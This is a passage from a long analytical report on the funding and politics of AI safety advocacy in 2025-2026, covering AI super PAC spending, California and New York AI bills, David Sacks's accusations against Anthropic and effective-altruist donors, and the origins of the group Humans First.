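But this money can't explain the RAISE Act, because the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Public First Action did not exist until November. Vlasto and Moffatt's campaign also helped to create a much richer opposition than the one they had set out to fight. At least one large donor was reacting to the industry. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular".

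Anthropic's role fits Bruce Yandle's theory better than it fits the talk of a cult. The company makes frontier models and has asked for stricter rules on them, and Citation Needed notes that critics suspect it of promoting policies that would help its business. Investors in its rivals had a plain interest in opposing stricter rules. Anthropic's interest is harder to pin down because it would also have to obey the rules, but voters had good reason to ask about both interests.

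### The primary and the midterms

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told the two AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The primary is therefore poor evidence of what Manhattan's Democrats thought of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher was hardly an ally. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

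Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found for The Intercept that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, put the total for the whole election cycle at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Her results for the closest races, with the New York primary added, include these:

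| Race | Network and position | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | more than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | about $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
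| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,428 | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $259,574 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,426 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,485 | Ricketts won |

Neither network can claim much from these results, because Republicans did badly generally and Democrats took control of Congress. Candidates the networks backed may have lost for reasons unconnected with AI. In South Carolina, though, the money itself became an issue, and Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading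 the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future had set up a committee to support candidates who favoured data centres, and Public First campaigned mainly for safeguards on AI models, so neither network explains the result. It shows that much of the public hostility to AI developed without the safety movement's donors. However, opposing a nearby data centre does not imply support for a law about biological weapons.

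Public First's choice of candidates is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a cult. Its Democratic arm spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who in 2023 had signed the House Science Committee's letter criticising AI safety research.

### What the filings leave out

The original charge depended on the network's obscurity. In 2023, Congress learned from a reporter's investigation who was paying for its AI fellows. By 2026, several news outlets were tracking each committee's election spending on both sides. Nobody could reasonably say that a hidden network was at work when its super PACs were buying millions of dollars of advertising under their own names. Critics could still ask where the super PACs got their money, and the safety side had become less open about this than it was during the fight over SB 1047, when its main donors published their grants.

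Transformer, which generally takes AI risk seriously, criticised Public First Action in the spring of 2026 for passing at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The filings in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, the second of which covers the Republican arm, show that the two committees had received about $23.3 million from Public First Action by the end of September, four-fifths of everything they had raised. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for elections, so if Public First Action kept to those terms, the $23.3 million came from other donors, whose names are not public. Some may well be effective altruists. Leading the Future's phrase about dark money was mostly accurate for the largest of Bores's backers.

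Leading the Future was more open about its donors, since its super PACs named them, but less open about where the money went. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

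Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, faces a more serious accusation. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED that it had used outside vendors to pay for influencer advertising on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing it, and had especially courted "left-of-center" influencers. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarises the story, but its publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, campaigns against large technology companies and is openly hostile. If Lorenz's report is right, viewers took a paid campaign for influencers' own opinions, which is closer to astroturfing than anything critics have documented about the groups behind SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

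## October and November 2025: The White House makes the charge

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to profit from regulation. In November he accused wealthy philanthropists of paying to turn Americans against AI. The two claims need separate answers because either could be true without the other.

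### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, extended the complaint to advocacy groups, describing an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

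Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, though he would have preferred a single federal standard. He compared the bill's transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem".

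Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm had invested in it. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Neither man addressed whether SB 53 would hurt start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 21 October without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise the helpful uses of AI and minimise the harmful ones. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described the statement as mainly an attempt to calm investors. But Amodei also defended SB 53. According to The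 Decoder's summary, he said the bill was a practical step in the absence of a federal law and was written to affect only companies making more than $500 million a year.

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". OpenAI was defending its subpoenas to nonprofits the same week, and safety groups told TechCrunch that both episodes were attempts to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

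### Who stood to gain from the bills

Regulatory capture usually burdens smaller competitors, but the size thresholds in both California bills put most of the costs on large developers. Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion by the end of 2025, judging by figures in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). That was far above SB 53's threshold, and nearly all the start-ups Sacks said he was defending were below it.

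If the bills had been a gift to the largest developers, those developers should also have wanted them. Mostly they did not:

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral at first; after amendments, thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Took no formal position, but asked for a way to be treated as compliant; said after passage that it could "live with it" |
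| Google | Opposed it unless amended | Did not publicly support it |
| Meta | Had "concerns" | Did not publicly support it |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Did not publicly support it |

A narrower version of the claim, that Anthropic had a commercial interest in SB 53, is sound. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so complying cost it little, while the law could force less careful rivals to spend money catching up. A company that sells itself as the safe choice may also benefit when everyone has to disclose their safety practices. But the rivals the law would affect are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which don't represent the start-up ecosystem.

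The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is harder to defend. Most of the AI bills before state legislatures had nothing to do with frontier models. Anthropic opposed the federal moratorium on state laws, but so did many Republican governors. It did not sponsor SB 1047, and its best-known contribution to that bill was getting a proposed regulator removed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. The endorsement came in September 2025, more than three months after the Senate first passed the bill and days before the final votes.

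Sacks's argument fits Anthropic's later proposals better. In June 2026 the company proposed letting the government block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). This is much closer to the licensing that Clark had criticised in 2023 as "picking winners". A rich company can more easily afford to wait for approval than a new one.

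Sacks, who had left the White House by August, repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast. Amodei then wrote on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks responded that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval. Kahn agreed that large firms can comply with regulation more easily, but noted that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The effect of an approval system on competition would depend on its thresholds and speed. SB 53 has no approval system, and a proposal from 2026 is weak evidence about why Anthropic supported a disclosure law the year before.

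In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) called the idea that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists". It is convenient partly because it lets them avoid arguing about the risks.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made a second, much broader claim in a post on X in November. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent about $1 billion to manufacture the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the claim for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. It is the strongest of the three claims critics have made since 2023, and Sacks applied it to public opinion as a whole instead of to a single bill.

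His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. She had spent years mapping the organisations that work on extreme risks from AI and the donors who fund them. The donors she named to Fortune were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She called Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, "by far" the largest.

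Her total has grown a good deal since she first published it:

| Where she gave it | Total | How she reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 2023 | $500 million | Grants since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy |
| Post on X | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | Two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, each with $665 million added for the Future of Life Institute |
| Review of 2024 | $1.6 billion | The same $665 million, about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, and other money |

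Techdirt's *2023*, the first of these reviews, drew on effective-altruist organisations' websites and two public databases of donations. It included Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, a smaller fund for long-term causes, and Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Weiss-Blatt left out grants for nearer problems such as privacy, disinformation and the effect of AI on jobs. That was sensible because her subject was extinction, but the total therefore cannot explain concern about the problems she excluded.

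The largest later addition to Weiss-Blatt's estimate was a gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. She explains in a post, preserved on a bookmarking page called *Test Information Space*, that neither earlier summary had counted it. The institute sold the tokens with the help of Bankman-Fried's companies, so it had the money before they collapsed in November 2022. Weiss-Blatt was right to add the gift, but UnHerd later wrote that her estimate had doubled since 2023, which makes it sound as if donors had doubled their spending.

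About 40% of the $1.6 billion is a $665 million gift to one institute from one donor. An institute can hold a gift like that for many years, so the money may not have been spent. Fortune's summary mistakenly treated this endowment as spending when it counted it as money already "poured" into a campaign.

The $780 million may include money for work other than AI safety. According to an endnote in Techdirt's *2024*, it combines three of Open Philanthropy's categories: advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and building up the field of people who work on such risks. Weiss-Blatt regards all three as names for funding AI safety groups. But catastrophic risks include pandemics, and Open Philanthropy's team for those risks also funds work on biological threats. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which also criticises the field, puts Open Philanthropy's spending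 on AI safety research at $336 million.

Still, $1 billion is not an absurd figure for the whole field. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy estimated that donors had spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024 alone. Sacks's number may even have been too low as a total for everything the donors had funded, but he was wrong to describe all of it as a campaign to change public opinion.

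### What the money bought

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of how much money went to research and how much to advocacy, and one would be hard to draw up. Think tanks that publish research on chip export controls, for example, usually hope officials will act on it.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants of $4.1 million to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $775,000 to a robotics and AI laboratory at Berkeley, and $441,613 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group that Senator Cruz wanted investigated. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), from the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, describes a test at Stanford of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, scholarships for researchers, and courses that had trained more than 4,500 people. It also mentions policy work at RAND and the Center for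 a New American Security.

Some of the money went towards persuading the public. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given $7.5 million to the science channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, which also makes popular videos. Together that is about 1% of $1 billion, and Kurzgesagt covers many subjects besides AI. The grants traced to Encode and to the lobbying arm that sponsored SB 1047 total about $3.5 million, or roughly a third of 1%. These amounts are not complete totals for advocacy, because they leave out the think tanks and most of the Future of Life Institute's campaigning. Even so, the headline figure of $1 billion is a poor guide to the amount behind a particular bill.

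For most of the period, the donors were more interested in persuading experts and officials than in persuading the public. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress came from people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years, not from splashy public communications". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said the field had traditionally "excluded the public by design". This fits poorly with Sacks's theory, but it supports the older complaint that the network sought influence in Washington with little public scrutiny.

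The movement was starting to change its approach when Sacks wrote his post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described paid work with online creators as a strategy shift after a decade of courting elite institutions. Everything on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million. Viewers can allow for a campaign's payment only if they know about it. Sacks's charge would be stronger if he had identified videos that hid their sponsors, but he relied on the size of the donors' spending.

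### Shared donors and disagreements

Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She told Fortune that this "inflated ecosystem" was top-down and not a grassroots movement. That description fits much of the professional field, which might be much smaller without Open Philanthropy. But an organisation that exists because of a donor can still disagree with the donor's other grantees.

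*Map of AI Safety v2*, which comes from within the field, sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories. Advocacy is one, and others include podcasts, forecasting, career support and several kinds of research. The map shows that these groups work on a common subject, but it cannot show whether any of them directs the others.

To show coordination, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence that the groups had agreed on a plan. Her review of 2024 suggests they had trouble doing so. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and another group wanted to ban the open release of models above the same level. The Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed a limit on open models a hundred times lower. "Narrow Path" proposed a 20-year pause. All of these proposals were stricter than SB 1047, so the groups clearly favored tighter regulation, but they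 did not propose the same rules.

Her list also includes a plan by Gladstone AI, whose report the US government had paid for under a $250,000 federal contract. Gladstone made alarming arguments about AI, but its inclusion is not evidence of effective-altruist funding. A list that includes some groups because of their donors and others because of their opinions cannot prove that the donors explain the opinions.

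The quarrels inside the network were often bitter. Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's "entanglement" with the company, although he thought effective altruism had probably done more good than harm on AI risk. Sacks would have agreed about the entanglement, but in October he had treated Anthropic as the force behind state regulation, while some of the people most worried about extinction regarded the company as part of the danger.

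Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, wondered why Sacks kept attacking safety advocates when populists angry about jobs were much more hostile to technology. He described the advocates as "perhaps the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among Sacks's opponents, and thought a feud within Silicon Valley partly explained the attacks. Krishnan had presented the same people as traditional allies of the left.

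### The funders' reply

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. They did not dispute Weiss-Blatt's total or directly address the claim that the organisation had bought a public relations campaign.

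Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a longer answer to Sacks, but its October article, published about a month before his post, deals with part of the problem. In it, Open Philanthropy admitted that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that other donors could correct their "blind spots". Many of its leading grantees wanted no single donor to provide more than half of their money. Open Philanthropy also said that some conservative groups doing useful work might not be a good fit for Good Ventures, which partly explains Krishnan's impression of the field's politics.

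The article advises policy groups to have "identifiable" donors who fit their political context, so that a conservative group has recognisably conservative funders. A group that names its conservative donors is not hiding where its money comes from, though a suspicious reader might take the passage as advice on making a centrally planned movement look diverse. The arrangement would be deceptive if those donors were passing on someone else's money, and nobody has shown that they were.

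### China, the United States and the reasons people worry

Sacks offered one piece of evidence that the money had worked, a survey in which 83% of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. He used the figures again at Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) traced them to a report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

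Results from the other countries in that report make his explanation unlikely. Ipsos, which ran the survey, found 80% optimism in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but only 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism was much lower "in Western countries". His explanation would require American donors to have made the Dutch slightly more pessimistic than Americans. Differences in wealth, economic growth and trust in institutions are more plausible causes. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban and better educated than the population.

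The trend also counts against Sacks's theory. The American figure had risen by four points since 2022, during the years when Weiss-Blatt thought the panic was at its height. Another question, from Pew Research Center, supports him slightly more. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in 2023. The open letters on extinction appeared in that period, but so did ChatGPT, and most people were using or reading about a chatbot for the first time, so the poll cannot separate the letters' effect from ChatGPT's.

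When Pew asked Americans who rated the risks of AI highly to explain why in 2025, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a newsletter article hostile to the "doomers", cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% feared permanent job losses. The article blames politicians such as Bernie Sanders for spreading that fear. Sanders and the unions were making this kind of argument about technology long before Open Philanthropy existed.

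Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, made the same point to Fortune. He said that people worried about cheating, bias and job loss, and that most of their fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Adelstein supports the movement, but Weiss-Blatt, a critic of it, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. She wrote that stories of human extinction had "failed to resonate with the public", according to the summary of her newsletter in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. If Weiss-Blatt, the main source for Sacks's theory, is right about that, the donors cannot have manufactured the public's distrust by promoting stories of extinction.

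A more limited complaint is easier to support. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that test messages to find which ones turn the public against AI. A group that believes in one danger but campaigns on another because it polls better is misleading people about its reasons. That is a fair criticism of the groups that do it, although political campaigns do it constantly and the listeners' worries about jobs are still real.

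Investors also blamed Amodei personally for the public's mood. He replied in August 2026 that the cause was "a crisis of trust" and that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

### What follows from funding

Adelstein also responded to Sacks that the agreement of some wealthy people that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right on that narrow point, because whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on Moskovitz's wealth. Even the hosts of All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, had repeatedly agreed on an earlier episode that existential risk from AI was real, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*.

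But Sacks was also claiming that people who worry about AI do so because someone paid to persuade them. Funding could in principle be evidence for that. Its strength depends on how much more often manufactured campaigns have large donors than sincere ones do.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the answer matters. Suppose someone initially thinks a campaign is equally likely to be sincere or manufactured. Suppose also that 80% of sincere national campaigns and 95% of manufactured ones have large donors. Learning that the campaign has large donors raises the probability that it is manufactured only slightly, from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.

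Concealment is different, because sincere campaigns seldom need to hide where they came from. Suppose that a careful investigation finds a concealed origin in 60% of manufactured campaigns and 5% of sincere ones. The results are then:

| What the investigator learns | Chance if sincere | Chance if manufactured | Probability that the campaign is manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has large donors | 80% | 95% | 54% |
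| It has a concealed origin | 5% | 60% | 92% |
| A careful search finds no concealed origin | 95% | 40% | 30% |

Someone who initially trusts the campaign, and sees only a 20% chance that it is manufactured, would move to 23% on learning about the donors and 75% on learning about the concealment. The last row of the table applies only if someone has really looked, so an organisation that nobody has investigated gets no credit for a clean record.

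Sacks could dispute the 80%. If only 30% of sincere campaigns had rich backers, the same donors would raise the probability from 50% to 76%. The argument therefore depends on how unusual large donors are in American politics, and they are common. The Ballmer Group and the Gates Foundation fund Economic Security Project, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early campaign for more housing. Three households supplied nearly all the money for Leading the Future's main committee, but that does not prove its donors are insincere about wanting less regulation.

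People on the safety side make the same inference when it suits them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group OpenAI had subpoenaed, argued that industry insiders were promoting much of the online backlash against AI safety. He conceded that many safety groups were well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". He will have good evidence if he can show that accounts posing as ordinary users were paid, but not if he can show only that investors agree with them.

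Funding matters much more when people judge a bill by how many experts support it. Suppose a reliable expert is twice as likely to support a good bill as a bad one. If five such experts reach their views independently and all support the bill, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 2^5, or 32. If all five follow one person's judgement, the odds only double. And if a donor chose the five because they already favoured bills of this kind, a legislator may learn almost nothing from their agreement, even if everyone is honest.

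The main difficulty with the think-tank grants of 2023 also applies to the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid the salaries of reporters it placed at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets. The center's donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The reporters may be honest, and their editors decide what to publish. But the same few donors may have funded a think tank's warning, a professor's endorsement and a news story about both. Publishing the grants lets readers take this into account if they look them up.

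A donor's financial interests can also matter. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested in Anthropic, so their grantees' arguments for rules that Anthropic also wanted deserve some extra scrutiny. It also helps to check whether the rules had supporters without that connection, as SB 1047 and SB 53 both did.

### The December order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Bove quotes its demand that American companies be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would override state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and after the Senate's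 99–1 vote in July the administration had no act of Congress to rely on.

The order argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and make the country lose its lead over its rivals. It did not repeat Sacks's claims about donors or "doomers". It singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, an issue that effective altruists had mostly left to others. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

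## 2026: Humans First, an open letter and attacks by Pentagon officials

In 2026, after the governors of California and New York had signed their AI safety laws, critics of effective altruism turned the same charge on Humans First, a populist group that organises protests against data centres, and on an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. By September Pentagon officials were denouncing effective altruism by name. Humans First deserves the closest look because staff of the Center for AI Safety set it up and seem to have done little to publicise their role, and nobody had found a similar arrangement behind the bills.

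### Who started Humans First

In January 2026 Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group that became Humans First in California. Zhang was managing director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, and Agarwal worked there on special projects. The group went public around the start of March with a series of town halls. It called itself a nonpartisan social movement that would put the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people".

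The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built and disguised for conservatives. The newsletter says that Zhang and Agarwal did not mention their day jobs, that the website left out the founders, and that the early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations close to effective altruism. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, had made the accusation by mid-May, when the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quoted him. David Sacks shared one of Schachtel's articles on X and called the group a "censorship power play".

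Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms the main facts, naming the same two founders and giving January as the date. It also reports that Joe Allen, a former writer and editor for Steve Bannon's War Room, began talks about the group with Zhang and Dan Hendrycks in the summer of 2025. NBC had reported that the centre "incubated" Humans First and gave it a start-up loan. The centre's staff also helped to find the group's leaders. They asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, who could head a conservative wing. He suggested Amy Kremer, another Tea Party veteran, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Transformer had little reason to exaggerate this, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

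The Dossier also cites The Verge, but for events that have no bearing on who incorporated Humans First. The Verge reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a joint statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Tegmark's institute among its supporters, along with the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

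It is less clear that anyone tried to keep the origin secret. At a town hall in a Manhattan church in March, a reporter for Spitfire News asked where the group's money came from. An organiser answered that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and that it had since become independent. People running a secret front would probably have avoided the question. But most of the more than fifty New Yorkers who had come to hear a self-described grassroots organisation would not have thought to ask it.

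Humans First meets some of the definition of astroturfing:

| Part of the definition | Evidence that it fits | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Organised and paid for | The centre's staff incorporated the group, and the centre lent it money and helped choose its leaders | None |
| Passed off as spontaneous | It called itself a movement of everyday people when it had few supporters beyond professionals | People with their own worries came to its town halls and protests |
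| Hidden origin | The website left out the founders, according to The Dossier | An organiser named the centre to a reporter within weeks of the launch |

This is closer to astroturfing than anything critics found behind SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. For its first few weeks, Humans First was a professional project that presented itself as a popular movement, and the people it wanted to recruit had a right to know that. The group's conduct is not evidence about the bills, because governors had signed or vetoed all three before it existed.

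### Kremer's answer

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. "I don't know who he is," she said. Open Philanthropy's grant records support her second claim, as the last grant they list to the centre is from October 2023. Schachtel's claim that Moskovitz indirectly funds Humans First is therefore weak. Jaan Tallinn, who gave the centre more than $1.1 million in late 2024, is a more likely indirect source, but nobody has traced the loan to a particular donor.

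Her third point may be formally true, but the centre's staff had helped to recruit her, and the group still owed the centre money that summer. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and Humans First did not answer a question about other funders. That is a poor position for a group that asks politicians to refuse money from "Big AI". However, its list of 11 companies includes Anthropic, in which both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested, and a front for Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to campaign against taking the company's money.

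The Examiner also quoted an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, that the movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years, nearly six times the figure Sacks had used. The Examiner presented this as money for the debate about AI, but by its own description the total includes left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grantmaking in general. The group's more specific complaint was that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Hiring people whom the other party trusts is normal lobbying, but the centre's search for a conservative leader looks much like the hiring the group criticised.

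### The people who turned up

Humans First began with a left and a right coalition. In April it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" chaired by Kremer, and the left coalition began to split off. Kremer said that the two sides used different language and could not keep their supporters' trust while they were formally tied together. In Transformer's view, the accusations about effective altruism also played a significant part. Allen, a founder who had wanted a group outside party politics, left. If the Center for AI Safety was secretly directing Humans First, it did not keep Allen or the two-coalition structure for more than a few months.

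The new leadership still asked for something the safety movement wanted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May, Kremer, Bannon, Steinhauser and dozens of other Trump allies urged the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Their proposal resembled the licensing that people in the network had recommended to Congress in 2023. It also put them at odds with the White House, which wanted light regulation and was trying to overturn most state AI laws.

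By July the group had turned to data centres. It staged 142 demonstrations, according to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026). One was in Hernando County, Florida, which had already approved a one-year moratorium on data-centre applications. A local group there wanted a permanent ban. Transformer's reporter went to another in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Residents had been fighting it at council meetings before Humans First got involved. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the march, learned only that day who Kremer was. The other protesters who talked to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

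So the protesters were not following the Center for AI Safety, and most of them had probably never heard of it. Even The Dossier grants that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may sincerely distrust AI. It says the coalition's architects "harvested" such views and did not create them. That description is accurate, and it applies to most political organisers. A Pew poll in 2025, before Humans First existed, found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

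A better complaint is about the choice of subject, because a resident who marches about a local data centre may add to the apparent support for a different cause. The Center for AI Safety is best known for its concern with the risk of extinction, which Americans rank last among their worries about AI, according to Seismic Foundation research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. An article on strategy in Transformer suggested that concerns such as job losses might be "the gateway that gets x-risk on the table", where "x-risk" means a danger to humanity's survival. But Humans First's organisers raised that danger openly at the Manhattan meeting, where they suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

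Other attacks on the group were weaker. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, emphasised the group's use of Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. But left-wing organisers had run half of Humans First until April, so its use of the platform shows little about who controlled the group afterwards. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, the consultancy Meta once hired to campaign against TikTok, said, apparently wrongly, that AI had generated the protesters in a photograph.

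### Gooden's letter

Some opponents of the data-centre protests suspected Chinese involvement. On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other members of Congress asked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, to investigate foreign-linked groups that were trying to influence AI policy. Their letter names Chinese and Russian state media, the Party for Socialism and Liberation, and Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds left-wing nonprofits (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). It does not mention effective altruism, Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz, Tallinn or Humans First.

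The letter's questions go beyond foreign governments. One is whether any group lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the law Senator Ted Cruz invoked against a British research centre in 2024. That could in principle cover an organisation with European donors who worry about AI. But all the evidence in the letter concerns rival states and the socialist left, so anyone who cites the letter against effective altruists is misreading it.

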